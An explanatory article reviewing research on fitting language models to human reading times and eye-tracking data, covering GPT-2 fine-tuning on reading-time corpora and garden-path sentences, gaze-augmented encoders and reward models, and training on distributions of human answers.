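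In a control experiment, they repeated the training with random numbers in place of the reading times, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. The best point in these runs was between 0% and 9.1% above the start, and 2.4% on average, compared with 26% for the real data. Choosing the best point therefore explains only a small part of the overall improvement. It could explain all of the improvement in the weakest case, GPT-2 large tuned on ZuCo and tested on Provo, where real reading times gave 2.1% and random numbers gave 2.4%.

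### What the models lost

Perplexity generally rose as the fit improved. Kiegeland and colleagues measured it when each model fitted the reading times best, usually near the end of training. They plot the increases without giving exact values. When Yoshida and colleagues reused the method, the perplexity of GPT-2 small rose by about half, and they describe their losses as comparable to the earlier ones.

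Accuracy on grammar fell much less, with the tuned models generally scoring slightly below the originals on BLiMP. Yoshida and colleagues again found something similar, with GPT-2 small falling from 82.1% to 80.3%. Kiegeland and colleagues also found that scores tended to drop slightly on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage. People can guess that word after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only the last sentence.

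A model's perplexity can rise sharply while its BLiMP score falls only slightly, because the model can assign much lower probability to every word and still rank the two sentences of a pair correctly. A nearly unchanged BLiMP score is therefore weak evidence that the model's probabilities are still good.

The damage was clearer in the text the models generated. Kiegeland and colleagues gave each model the first three words of 500 news articles, had it generate up to 50 more tokens, and measured distinct words as a percentage of all words in each continuation. A lower percentage means more repetition. The table shows this percentage for models tuned and tested on the same corpus, again first without a penalty and then with λ = 500.

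| Distinct words in generated text | Before tuning | Dundee | Provo | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 82.5 | 81.1 / 76.6 | 72.2 / 69.5 | 79.6 / 75.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 84.4 | 80.8 / 83.2 | 67.5 / 75.9 | 85.0 / 81.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 84.8 | 67.1 / 82.4 | 68.9 / 76.8 | 84.6 / 81.1 |

Fine-tuning on Provo did the most consistent damage. Provo is the smallest corpus, so a likely cause is repeated training on the same few sentences. The low figure for GPT-2 large on Dundee is harder to interpret, because the three runs differed so much (the error is 14.7 points) that training probably broke down in at least one of them.

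According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence, without sharp peaks of surprisal. A model fitted to readers might learn to write that way, so Kiegeland and colleagues also tested the generated text for this. They used a separate small model, Pythia-70m, to compute the surprisal of each generated word, and measured how much surprisal varied within a text.

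Without a penalty, the variance rose in all nine same-corpus cases, so information was spread less evenly across the text. For GPT-2 large tuned on ZuCo, it doubled from 6.7 to 13.9. With a penalty of λ = 500, it fell below the original level in eight of the nine cases. Kiegeland and colleagues suggest that fitting a model to reading times might promote a more even spread of information.

Repetition may be a simpler explanation for the evenness under the penalty. Repeated words are easy to predict, so surprisal has little room to vary in a text full of them. The results for GPT-2 small tuned on Provo fit this account. With the penalty, the variance of surprisal in its text fell from 5.7 to 4.1, but average surprisal also fell, from 2.6 to 2.2, and the share of distinct words dropped by 13 percentage points. A fair test of the hypothesis would have to compare equally repetitive texts.

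### What the KL penalty saves

Kiegeland and colleagues also trained with λ at 5, 50 and 500. At larger values, perplexity rose less and fit improved less. At 500, the gains in fit ranged from 2.6% to 41.1%, and the three runs of each experiment agreed more closely. BLiMP scores still dropped, but by less.

These values are far higher than the usual ones in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward is in squared milliseconds. As a rough example, a regression with a typical miss of 63 milliseconds has a squared error of about 4,000. An improvement like that of GPT-2 small on Dundee, from 0.0078 to 0.0111 nats per word, lowers this error by about 26. With λ = 500, the penalty for a divergence of 0.05 nats is 25, which cancels almost all of the improvement. A divergence of that size corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 5% on text written by the original model. With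 λ = 5, the same improvement would offset a divergence a hundred times larger, so the penalty would hardly restrain the model.

The penalty reduced gains much less on new corpora than on the training corpus. With λ = 500, the average gain fell from 45% to 26% on the same corpus, but only from 16% to 13% on a different one. In 7 of the 18 transfers, the penalised model improved more than the unpenalised one. Much of the unpenalised models' gain was evidently specific to the texts and readers of one corpus, and some of the damage to their text prediction came with no improvement that carried over to other corpora.

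The penalty was a less reliable safeguard for generated text. It reduced repetition in four of the nine same-corpus cases and increased it in the other five, including all three for GPT-2 small. If the penalty simply kept a model closer to the original, the penalised model's repetition should fall between that of the original and the unpenalised model, but in these five cases it does not. One possible reason is that the penalty probably applied only to contexts from the human-written training sentences, in which case nothing directly restrained the model when it was continuing its own text.

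### Is the loss specific to human data?

The experiment shows that this kind of training makes the models worse at predicting text, but not that they got worse because they became more like readers. Training for 5,000 steps towards almost any other target might also damage a model that was good at predicting text.

The control with random reading times could have settled this, but the paper reports its effect only on prediction error and the fit to readers, not on perplexity, BLiMP or generated text. Random targets usually made both prediction error and fit worse, so the gains in fit depend on real human data. If random targets raised perplexity as much as real ones, most of the loss would come from the training procedure. A much smaller rise would be good evidence for a real conflict between predicting readers and predicting text.

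The experiments with different values of λ do not help distinguish between these explanations, because a larger penalty limits every change to the model's probabilities, useful or not. Fit and perplexity would therefore rise and fall together even if the damage were an avoidable by-product.

During tuning, the regression's coefficient for surprisal tended to rise, so each bit of surprisal corresponded to more milliseconds of reading time. If the models had scaled up all their surprisals by the same factor, as in the last row of the worked example, the coefficient would have fallen, so such scaling is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher perplexity. A uniform upward shift in surprisal is still possible, because it would change only the regression's constant, which showed no consistent trend without the penalty.

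The coefficient for length tended to fall, which Kiegeland and colleagues take to mean that surprisal had become more important. It could also mean that the tuned model now gives longer words higher surprisals regardless of context. The reward neither favours nor penalises this change, but the change would make the model worse at predicting text.

At least part of the loss is probably real. Oh and Linzen argue that current models know and remember more than readers do. If so, a faithful model of a reader would have to give up some of its ability to predict text. They also point to the pretraining objective, which rewards a model only for the exact next word and so encourages sharp predictions, whereas readers seem to have broader expectations based on meaning. It is unclear how much of the loss in GPT-2 comes from losing superhuman knowledge, since GPT-2 models are weak by current standards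 and have less of it to lose.

A larger or more recent model could gain more from fine-tuning, because it would probably start with a poorer fit to readers, but it could also lose more, because its knowledge would probably go further beyond theirs. No one seems to have published a replication on such a model. Two years later, Yoshida and colleagues again used GPT-2 small, medium and large.

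## Does fitting a model to hard sentences help or harm it elsewhere?

Kiegeland and colleagues trained on ordinary prose, where few words slow readers down much. Yoshida and colleagues adapted the method to garden-path sentences, in which readers settle on a wrong analysis and discover the mistake at a known point in the sentence. The slowdown is large but limited to a few words, so in principle a model could match it by raising its surprisal at those words and changing little else. These sentences are therefore a good test of whether a model must get worse at predicting text to fit readers better.

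### Three kinds of misleading sentence

The sentences come from *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), a study of self-paced reading by 2,000 people. Each misleading sentence has a control version with an extra word or comma that prevents the misreading. The table shows the addition in brackets.

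| Kind | Sentence | What readers first assume | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fed" | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl gave food to the lamb | Somebody fed lamb to the girl, who remained calm |
| "found" | The girl found (that) the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl came across the lamb | The girl learned that the lamb was calm |
| "attacked" | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb stayed calm |

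The "fed" sentences have the same structure as "the horse raced past the barn fell". In all three kinds, "remained" does not fit how readers have understood the sentence so far, and they slow down on it and the next two words. The extra reading time compared with the control is called the garden-path effect. It is largest in "fed" sentences and smallest in "found" sentences.

### Why untuned models predict so little of the slowdown

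In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) roughly estimate how much higher a model's surprisal would have to be to predict how much people slow down on "fed" sentences. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the three critical words than they do in the control, while GPT-2's surprisal for those words is about 4 bits higher. In the ordinary sentences of the same experiment, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the model predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, predicting a slowdown of 300 milliseconds would take 150 extra bits, or 50 per word, which means giving each word a probability about a million billion times lower than in the control.

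Untuned models also rank the three kinds of sentence in the wrong order of difficulty, so no single rate for converting bits of surprise into milliseconds of reading time could correct their predictions. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022), by Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, tested whether models give grammar too little weight compared with word choice. Even when grammatical surprise was counted separately, the predicted slowdowns were too small.

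Readers may keep fewer analyses of a sentence in mind than a model does. A reader who has dropped the correct analysis of "the girl fed the lamb" should find "remained" more surprising than one who still has it in mind. Timkey and colleagues tested this with 20 networks that predict words together with their grammatical structure, varying the number of candidate analyses the networks kept from one to 1,000. Networks that kept between two and ten predicted larger slowdowns than those that kept hundreds, but the predictions were still far too small, even when the researchers removed every analysis in which the girl is the one being fed. The networks gave "remained" too much probability under an analysis that makes it ungrammatical.

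Timkey and colleagues conclude that a theory of reading probably needs a separate repair process, called reanalysis. But if a network gives too much probability to an ungrammatical word, further training might correct the error, and Yoshida and colleagues tried this.

### How they changed the training

Yoshida and colleagues estimate the regression's coefficients, β, outside the critical region and apply them to every word, because under surprisal theory a bit of surprisal costs the same reading time everywhere. Training minimises

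(1/N) Σ (RT − x·β)² + λ‖β − β₀‖²,

where RT is a word's reading time, x holds its predictors, N is the number of words, β₀ holds the coefficients obtained with the original model, and λ is 100. The predictors include the surprisal of the two preceding words, which Kiegeland and colleagues left out. There is no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective directly protects the prediction of ordinary text.

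The second term is meant to stop the model from lowering its surprisal at ordinary words. Suppose that three such words have surprisals of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and that people read them in 300, 304 and 308 milliseconds. The slope is 2 milliseconds per bit, so an extra 4 bits at "remained" predict a slowdown of 8 milliseconds. If training shrinks the ordinary surprisals to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 bits, the slope rises to 20 milliseconds per bit. The same 4 bits then predict a slowdown of 80 milliseconds, although the surprisal of "remained" has not changed.

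The penalty discourages this trick but doesn't rule it out. Raising one coefficient by 2 adds 400 to the loss, the same amount as a 20-millisecond error on every word. Yoshida and colleagues report the predicted slowdowns in milliseconds, not bits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from higher surprisal at the critical words and how much from a steeper slope.

They had 23 usable pairs of each kind. In each round, they held out one pair of each kind and trained on the others, about 1,645 words in all. The training sentences shared no critical words or ambiguity-causing verbs with the held-out ones, so a model could not succeed by memorising that people read "remained" slowly. They used 39 ordinary sentences from the same experiment to convert surprisal into milliseconds for the test.

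### What the tuned models predict

GPT-2 small matched readers best. The table shows how much of the human slowdown it predicted on held-out sentences, at the word after "remained".

| Share of human slowdown predicted | "fed" | "found" | "attacked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 7% | 19% | 15% |
| Tuned on all three kinds | 73% | 83% | 73% |
| Tuned on that kind only | 67% | 73% | 54% |

Tuning on all three kinds of sentence also corrected the order of the predicted delays. The original models predicted the longest delay for "attacked" sentences, but the tuned models predicted it for "fed" sentences, which also delay people the most.

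A model tuned on one kind of garden-path sentence also predicts longer delays for the others. After training on "fed" sentences alone, GPT-2 small predicts a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for "found" sentences, up from 9.6, and 48.9 for "attacked" sentences, up from 18.1. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths. It learned less about how hard each kind is, since it predicts nearly the same delay for both, while the percentages in the table imply human slowdowns of about 50 milliseconds for "found" and 120 for "attacked".

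More surprisingly, tuning on these odd sentences improved the fit to ordinary reading. Yoshida and colleagues tested all three sizes of GPT-2 on the Natural Stories corpus, on passages from the Brown corpus of American English, and on the UCL corpus, which uses unpublished novels. The fit improved in all nine cases. According to *surprisal is Not a Theory*, the original release of Natural Stories paired each self-paced reading time with a neighbouring word, an error that its compilers announced only in May 2025. But that error cannot explain the improvement on Brown and UCL.

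### Is "largely preserved" a fair description?

The table shows perplexity on the three corpora and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test, before and after tuning on all three kinds of sentence.

| Model | Natural Stories | Brown | UCL | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 53 → 80 | 78 → 130 | 61 → 100 | 82.1% → 80.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 44 → 59 | 65 → 93 | 51 → 73 | 82.7% → 82.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 39 → 77 | 60 → 121 | 48 → 82 | 83.6% → 80.7% |

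For GPT-2 small, the rise in perplexity from 53 to 80 means that average surprisal on Natural Stories increased by about 0.6 bits per token. Very little of this can come from garden-path sentences. Even if one token in a hundred forced readers to reanalyse the sentence, each would need 60 extra bits to raise the average by 0.6, and such words are surely much rarer in ordinary prose. Training must have raised surprisal at ordinary words too, so the models did not learn a change limited to garden-path sentences, which would have barely affected the average.

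Yoshida and colleagues nevertheless describe the models' general abilities as "largely preserved", partly because the losses are comparable to those in the earlier study by Kiegeland and colleagues. But that study presented its losses as evidence that fitting a model to readers makes it worse at predicting text. The two papers therefore report roughly similar results and differ mainly in how they describe them.

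Their other reason is that perplexity stays far below 50,257, the score of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability, and BLiMP accuracy stays well above 50%, the score of a model that guesses between the two sentences in each pair. A model could forget most of what it learned in pretraining and still beat both scores.

GPT-2 large has six and a half times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Its average surprisal on Natural Stories is about 0.44 bits lower, and its BLiMP accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher. Tuning GPT-2 small raises its surprisal and lowers its accuracy by more than these differences. The tuned GPT-2 large predicts text worse than the untuned GPT-2 small, although its losses varied a lot between rounds.

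A fairer description is that the models kept nearly all of their measured grammatical ability but lost a substantial part of their ability to predict text. GPT-2 medium came closest to fitting the original description. It lost half a percentage point on BLiMP, but its perplexity on Natural Stories still rose by a third. Yoshida and colleagues also did not examine generated text, where Kiegeland and colleagues found the clearest damage.

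### A test on relative clauses

If this method could fit any pattern of reading times, we would learn little about predictability from its success on garden-path sentences. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tried it on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Surprisal theory predicts the opposite, because readers expect a verb after "the reporter that the senator". The usual explanation is that when readers reach "attacked" in the first phrase, they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back.

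The fit was much poorer this time. Before tuning, the models on average predicted a small speed-up at the verb. After tuning, they predicted a slowdown, but the best model, GPT-2 large, captured only 22% of the human effect. The fit to ordinary reading got worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and corpus.

GPT-2 small's perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 70, less than after training on garden-path sentences, but its BLiMP accuracy fell further, to 78.7%. GPT-2 large lost more than six percentage points on BLiMP. Higher perplexity alone cannot explain why garden-path training improved the fit to ordinary reading, because perplexity rose here too and the fit usually got worse.

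A likely reason for the difference is that the untuned models already had higher surprisal at "remained" in the misleading sentences than in the controls, so training had to widen an existing gap. With relative clauses, training had to reverse the gap by making a verb less probable where English grammar calls for it, which could plausibly damage the model's grammar.

The comparison is not entirely even, however. Yoshida and colleagues left the surprisal of preceding words out of the relative-clause regression, so that the models could not fit slow reading at the verb as a delayed effect of the unexpected noun "senator". The garden-path models did have this way of fitting the data. Yoshida and colleagues also had only 24 pairs of sentences, and acknowledge that more data might overcome the failure.

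### Could any result count against surprisal theory?

Language models had repeatedly failed on garden-path sentences, which looked like strong evidence that surprisal could not explain why these sentences are hard. Researchers knew that an untested model might succeed, but thought it unlikely. Yoshida and colleagues have now built a model that largely succeeds, so the other models' failures are much weaker evidence.

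However, Yoshida and colleagues worry that researchers could tune a network to fit almost any reading times, which would make the theory impossible to falsify in practice. The poor result on relative clauses suggests a limit to what tuning can fit, but only for this method and this amount of data.

Cotterell raises the same objection and points out that the theory had been testable because researchers tacitly assumed that the right distribution is the one that produced the training text. Under that assumption, models that predict text better should also predict reading times better, so it counted against the theory when larger models began to predict them worse. Fine-tuning on reading times gives up that assumption.

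One of the two remedies Yoshida and colleagues propose is to restrict which distributions count, building on Hale's principle that "frequency affects performance". Researchers might accept only models trained on natural text, and perhaps on no more text than a person encounters. A strict version of this rule would exclude Yoshida and colleagues' own tuned models, because their probabilities at "remained" come partly from reading times.

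The other remedy is to claim that readers' brains hold several analyses at once, with different probabilities. Researchers could then look for the competing analyses in the brain before the reader reaches "remained". Surprisal theory would be wrong if readers held only one. If they hold several, the correct analysis is already among them, and readers don't need to build it through reanalysis. Without this claim, both accounts can be true, since surprisal could describe how much effort a word takes and reanalysis could describe what that effort involves.

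Researchers can also change the measure of difficulty instead of retraining the model on data from readers. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, trained a parser to assign probabilities to the possible structures of a sentence, and measured how far those probabilities shift when the next word appears. "The dog chased the cat" and "the dog chased the table" have the same structure, so the last word may cause a similar shift in both, although "table" has much higher surprisal than "cat".

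This measure puts the three kinds of garden-path sentence in the right order of difficulty, even when Zhou and colleagues use only ordinary sentences to convert it to milliseconds. It predicts too small a slowdown, and it is no better than rival measures at predicting which sentences of the same kind are harder. But the parser never trained on reading times, so the correct order is stronger evidence for the theory behind it than the same result from a model tuned on these sentences.

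Eye tracking casts more doubt on the tuned models. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 368 people reading garden-path sentences in full. When readers moved straight on from the critical word, surprisal from untuned models largely accounted for the delay. Much of the extra reading time came from rereading, and none of 409 sets of surprisal estimates explained that part.

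In self-paced reading, people cannot go back, so the time between key presses may include both the delay caused by a surprising word and the time spent repairing a misreading. Yoshida and colleagues trained their models on those times, so the models' estimates of surprise at a word may include repair time. If so, the models should predict too long a delay for readers who continue without going back. Testing the tuned models on the eye-tracking data would show whether they do.

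## Why do some eye-tracking studies find no loss?

Fitting GPT-2's surprisals to reading times raised its perplexity and slightly lowered its grammar scores. Other researchers have added eye-tracking data to models and found that performance on language tasks did not fall, or even improved. In *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2025) conclude that gaze data does not reduce task performance.

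These studies used RoBERTa-base, an encoder, which reads a whole sentence at once and doesn't predict the next word. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in hidden words. It turns each word into a vector of 768 numbers, and researchers add a small output layer that turns the vectors into whatever answer they need.

### Gaze as an extra task

The gaze data came from GECO, in which people read an Agatha Christie novel of about 56,000 words. Dini and colleagues used data from the twelve readers who finished the book, and trained separate models for each because reading habits vary so much. For every word, an extra output layer predicted first fixation duration, gaze duration, total reading time, and the number of fixations both on the first pass and overall. On held-out sentences, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the reader's actual behaviour, ranging from 0.16 to 0.50 across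 readers.

They then tested several ways of combining this training with ordinary tasks. The tasks were the nine in GLUE, a standard collection for language understanding, and one in which the model predicts how complex people find a sentence. The table shows four of them. In CoLA the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and guessing scores zero. In RTE and MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive. The last column gives the correlation between the model's attention and the readers' gaze after training, averaged over tasks.

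| Training | CoLA | RTE | MNLI | SST-2 | Average of all tasks | Match to gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Gaze first, then task | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Gaze and task in alternate steps | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Task plus predicted gaze on the task's own sentences | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
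| Gaze first, then a low-rank adapter for the task | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

(For the fourth row, Dini and colleagues give an average of 0.76, but the individual scores average 0.80.)

Training on gaze first and then on the task lowers the average score by only 0.01, and the paper bases its claim of no harm on this average. But scores fell by 0.07 on RTE and 0.04 on CoLA. RTE scores tend to be noisy because the task has only about 2,500 training examples. CoLA has 8,500, and its score fell under every method. CoLA also tests grammar most directly, so the result is closer to the small BLiMP losses in the reading-time studies than the paper's conclusion suggests.

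Scores fell much further when Dini and colleagues froze the gaze-trained model and trained only a new output layer for the task. The average was 0.50, and CoLA fell to zero. We can't tell from these scores whether gaze training did damage that task training repaired when all the weights could change, because Dini and colleagues compared them with the scores of a model that could adjust all its weights to the task. A frozen RoBERTa that had never seen gaze data might have done just as badly.

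### Changes inside the model

Dini and colleagues compared attention with gaze by correlating total reading times with the weight each word receives when the model builds its vector for the start-of-sentence marker. In the last layer, gaze training raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.29. But they used the absolute values of the correlations, so a model that gave the least weight to the words people spent longest reading would also score well.

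Much of this similarity disappeared when the model was then trained on a task. After full training on MNLI, SST-2 and two other GLUE tasks, the gaze-trained model's attention matched readers' no better than that of a model trained only on the task. Full training therefore kept the least of the gaze training, although it protected task scores best. Scores on those four tasks may have stayed the same only because the task training overwrote what the model had learned from gaze.

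That can't be the whole explanation, because one method kept the model's attention correlated with gaze without lowering its scores on two tasks, MNLI and SST-2. The method trained the model on predicted gaze and the task together, using the same sentences. The correlation with gaze was 0.28 on MNLI and 0.31 on SST-2. Both tasks have tens or hundreds of thousands of training examples. On RTE, which has far fewer, the model scored 0.17 lower than it did without gaze.

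Gaze training also compressed the model's sentence vectors. On sentences from GECO, the original RoBERTa's vectors effectively used 297 of their 768 dimensions, and the gaze-trained model's used 160. Training on tasks alone also compressed them, to 186 dimensions on average, and on sentences from the web both kinds of training resulted in 198 dimensions. Dini and colleagues suggest that gaze data may make representations more efficient, but the compression looks like a common effect of fine-tuning rather than a sign that the model's processing had become more like human reading.

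### Scanpaths as input

Earlier studies gave the model eye movements as input instead of having it predict them. In *PLM-AS*, Yang and Hollenstein (2023) passed a sentence through BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, and rearranged the resulting word vectors to follow a person's scanpath, the sequence of words on which a reader's eyes land, including skips and returns. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then used the rearranged vectors to classify the sentence as positive or negative.

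On two collections of about 1,000 sentences each, this raised F1, a measure of classification accuracy, from 89.7 to 90.5 and from 83.0 to 83.8. Part of the gain came from the extra network. When Yang and Hollenstein gave it the words in their normal order, the scores were 89.8 and 83.4, so the human scanpaths added 0.7 and 0.4 points. Random words or shuffled fixations led to lower scores than the real scanpaths. On a third collection, the model trained on one of the original collections gained 1.3 points, and the model trained on the other lost 1.1.

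A system like this needs an eye tracker whenever anyone uses it. Deng, Prasse and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding*, replaced the human scanpaths with artificial ones. They first trained the scanpath generator on data from 69 people reading 5,456 sentences, then kept adjusting it during training on the task. They compared the combined model with plain BERT on eight GLUE tasks, using different numbers of training examples.

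| Training examples per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, BERT | 60.50 | 67.23 | 70.49 | 78.54 |
| Average, with scanpaths | 62.75 | 68.64 | 71.78 | 78.51 |
| CoLA, BERT | 17.0 | 35.6 | 39.9 | 53.9 |
| CoLA, with scanpaths | 24.1 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |

The average gain falls from 2.25 points with 200 examples to zero with the full data. The last column uses a different test set, so only comparisons within a column are exact. On CoLA, scanpaths help when there are few examples but lower the score by 3.7 points with the full data. Deng and colleagues expected a loss there because grammaticality depends on word order, which the scanpath scrambles.

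It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from human gaze. In a separate test on sentiment, plain BERT scored 82.9, and the model with artificial scanpaths scored 85.4. When Deng and colleagues skipped the generator's training on human readers, the model still scored 85.0. The standard errors are about 1.6 to 2.3 points, so the results show no clear advantage from the human training. *Longer Fixations, More Computation* (2023) also found that human fixation data was of limited use to its recurrent networks, which do more computation on words with longer fixations. Fixation times that the networks produced themselves gave promising results.

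In later work, the finished model did not take gaze data as input. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision* (Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds a gaze module and an extra loss term during fine-tuning, then discards the module, and reports better GLUE scores than ordinary fine-tuning. *Gaze-infused BERT* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) builds gaze into BERT's attention and reports gains across 15 datasets. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) trains with both human and artificial gaze and reports gains on CoLA, the task on which scores fell in the studies above. Using gaze data therefore does not always make a model worse at grammatical judgements.

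### Reward models and brain recordings

Since 2024, researchers have also used gaze to train reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller model to estimate how long a person would look at each word of an answer, and gave the reward model these estimates along with the text. Adding the estimates raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 65.9% to 70.2% on OASST1, a set of conversations rated by volunteers, and from 54.7% to as much as 62.3% on HelpSteer2, another set of rated answers.

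These gains are bigger than those on GLUE, but the tests are small. The OASST1 test has 416 comparisons, so the improvement amounts to about 18 more correct choices. The models without gaze were also weak, scoring between 41% and 51% on RewardBench, a separate test where guessing gives about 50%. Gaze raised their scores to around 60%.

The gaze estimates come from the text alone, so they contain nothing about the people who compared the answers. The model that made them had learned from people reading material such as novels and news. The estimates could still help the reward model by indicating which words matter. But the model it was compared with received no extra input, so the result doesn't show whether the numbers have to resemble human gaze to help.

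Readers also take in words near the one they are looking at, mostly to its right. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore spread each estimated reading time over the neighbouring words, and accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. A spread of equal width on both sides did almost as well, at 74.2%, so the humanlike asymmetry contributed little. Lee and colleagues suggest that the results became more stable because smoothing removes noise, which may also explain the gain in accuracy. Their baseline already includes gaze, so these figures don't show how much gaze adds.

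A better reward model is useful only if it helps to train a better chatbot. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) tested two ways of using gaze in that training. One used a reward model with gaze input. The other divided an ordinary reward among the words of an answer, giving a larger share to words with longer estimated reading times. Both reached about the same final quality as training without gaze, but sooner. Dividing the reward cut training from 41 steps to 22 for a LLaMA model and from 53 to 31 for Mistral. This speed-up may come from dividing the reward among words rather than from the gaze data, because earlier work had achieved a speed-up using the reward model's own attention, without any human data.

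Studies using brain recordings have had similar results. Toneva and Wehbe (2019) altered the attention in BERT's early layers, which improved its predictions of brain activity, and found that the altered model also did better on tests of grammar. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and reported no harm to its performance on language tasks. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, a method they call brain-tuning, and the models became better at tasks that depend on meaning. Both fine-tuning studies trained models to predict brain activity from their internal vectors, rather than training them on the probability of a word.

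### How the designs differ

The studies that found a clear loss used human data very differently from those that found none.

| Study | What the human data shape | What else training aims for | What researchers tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiegeland and colleagues | Word probabilities | In some runs, staying close to the original model | Perplexity, grammar, last-word prediction, generated text |
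| Yoshida and colleagues | Word probabilities | Stable regression coefficients | Perplexity, grammar |
| Dini and colleagues | Gaze predictions from a separate output layer | Correct answers on a task | The same task |
| Deng and colleagues | The generator of scanpaths | Correct answers on a task | The same task |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | A separate gaze predictor, then frozen | Choosing the preferred answer | Choosing the preferred answer |

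The best-supported explanation is that the tests could miss a loss. In the reading-time studies, BLiMP scores fell only slightly even where perplexity rose sharply. Studies of encoders usually report only task scores, which could miss similar damage to a model's probabilities. Dini and colleagues, for example, did not check whether RoBERTa could still fill in hidden words after gaze training.

The eye-tracking studies may also have found no loss because their training did less damage. An encoder with a separate output for gaze can predict that readers will spend 240 milliseconds on "barked" without changing how probable it considers the word, whereas the objectives in the reading-time studies change word probabilities directly. It is conjecture that the separate output protects those probabilities in practice, because it shares almost all its weights with the rest of the model.

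The type of gaze data may add to this difference. Long and rare words take longer to read, and an encoder's vectors probably already encode length and frequency. Much of the gaze task could therefore be easy. Kiegeland and colleagues included length and frequency separately in the regression, which left surprisal to account for the rest. None of these studies tested how much this matters.

Partial evidence suggests that training on a task limits how much gaze data changes the model. Full training on a task removed much of RoBERTa's gaze-like attention but left its scores mostly intact, much as a strong KL penalty limited both the gains and the losses in GPT-2. But training on a task such as judging film reviews preserves only the abilities that task requires, and does not directly protect the model's ability to predict text.

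The difference between encoders and models that generate text is harder to assess, because the studies above changed the type of model together with the objective and the tests. Some recent work on programming provides part of the missing evidence. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) fine-tunes a model that still learns to predict the next piece of code, but adjusts the penalty for errors according to how closely the model's attention matches that of programmers. *EyeMulator* (2025) also uses a two-part loss, with gaze data from 27 people reading and writing Java.

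The same approach could distinguish between the explanations for ordinary text. Researchers could train two copies of GPT-2 on the same passages with the usual next-word loss, and give one of them an extra output that predicts gaze. If their perplexities stayed equal, gaze data would not be harmful in itself. Researchers could then train a third copy with the same next-word loss while also fitting its surprisals to the reading times, to measure how much of the damage comes from using the model's probabilities to match readers.

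## What happens when a model is trained on the spread of human answers?

When people guess a word, label a sentence or answer a survey, the share who give each answer is a probability, so training can compare it directly with the probability the model assigns to that answer. Reading times, by contrast, influence the model's probabilities only through a regression, which does not determine the overall level or spread of those probabilities.

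### Why the loss is lowest when the model matches people

Suppose a question has several options. Let p_c be the share of people who choose option c, and q_c the model's probability for it. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of people's answers under the model:

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split it into two parts:

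H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log p_c + Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c).

The first part depends only on how much people disagree, so training cannot change it. The second is the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1:

−KL = Σ p_c log(q_c / p_c) ≤ Σ p_c (q_c / p_c − 1) = Σ q_c − Σ p_c ≤ 0,

where the sums cover the options that somebody chose. The divergence is zero only if q_c = p_c for every option, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people.

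A model computes a score for each option, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The derivative of the loss with respect to option c's score is q_c − p_c, where q_c is the model's probability for that option and p_c is the share of people who chose it. If 60% of people choose an option and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, training lowers the score until the probability reaches 0.6. Training on the majority's answer alone treats the majority's share as 1, so it keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

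The same holds for training on individual answers, because averaging the loss over everyone's answers to a question gives the same formula. But when each prompt also describes the person, it may have only one answer in the training data. The model can then learn the spread only by making similar predictions for similar people, and with enough repetition it could memorise individual answers instead.

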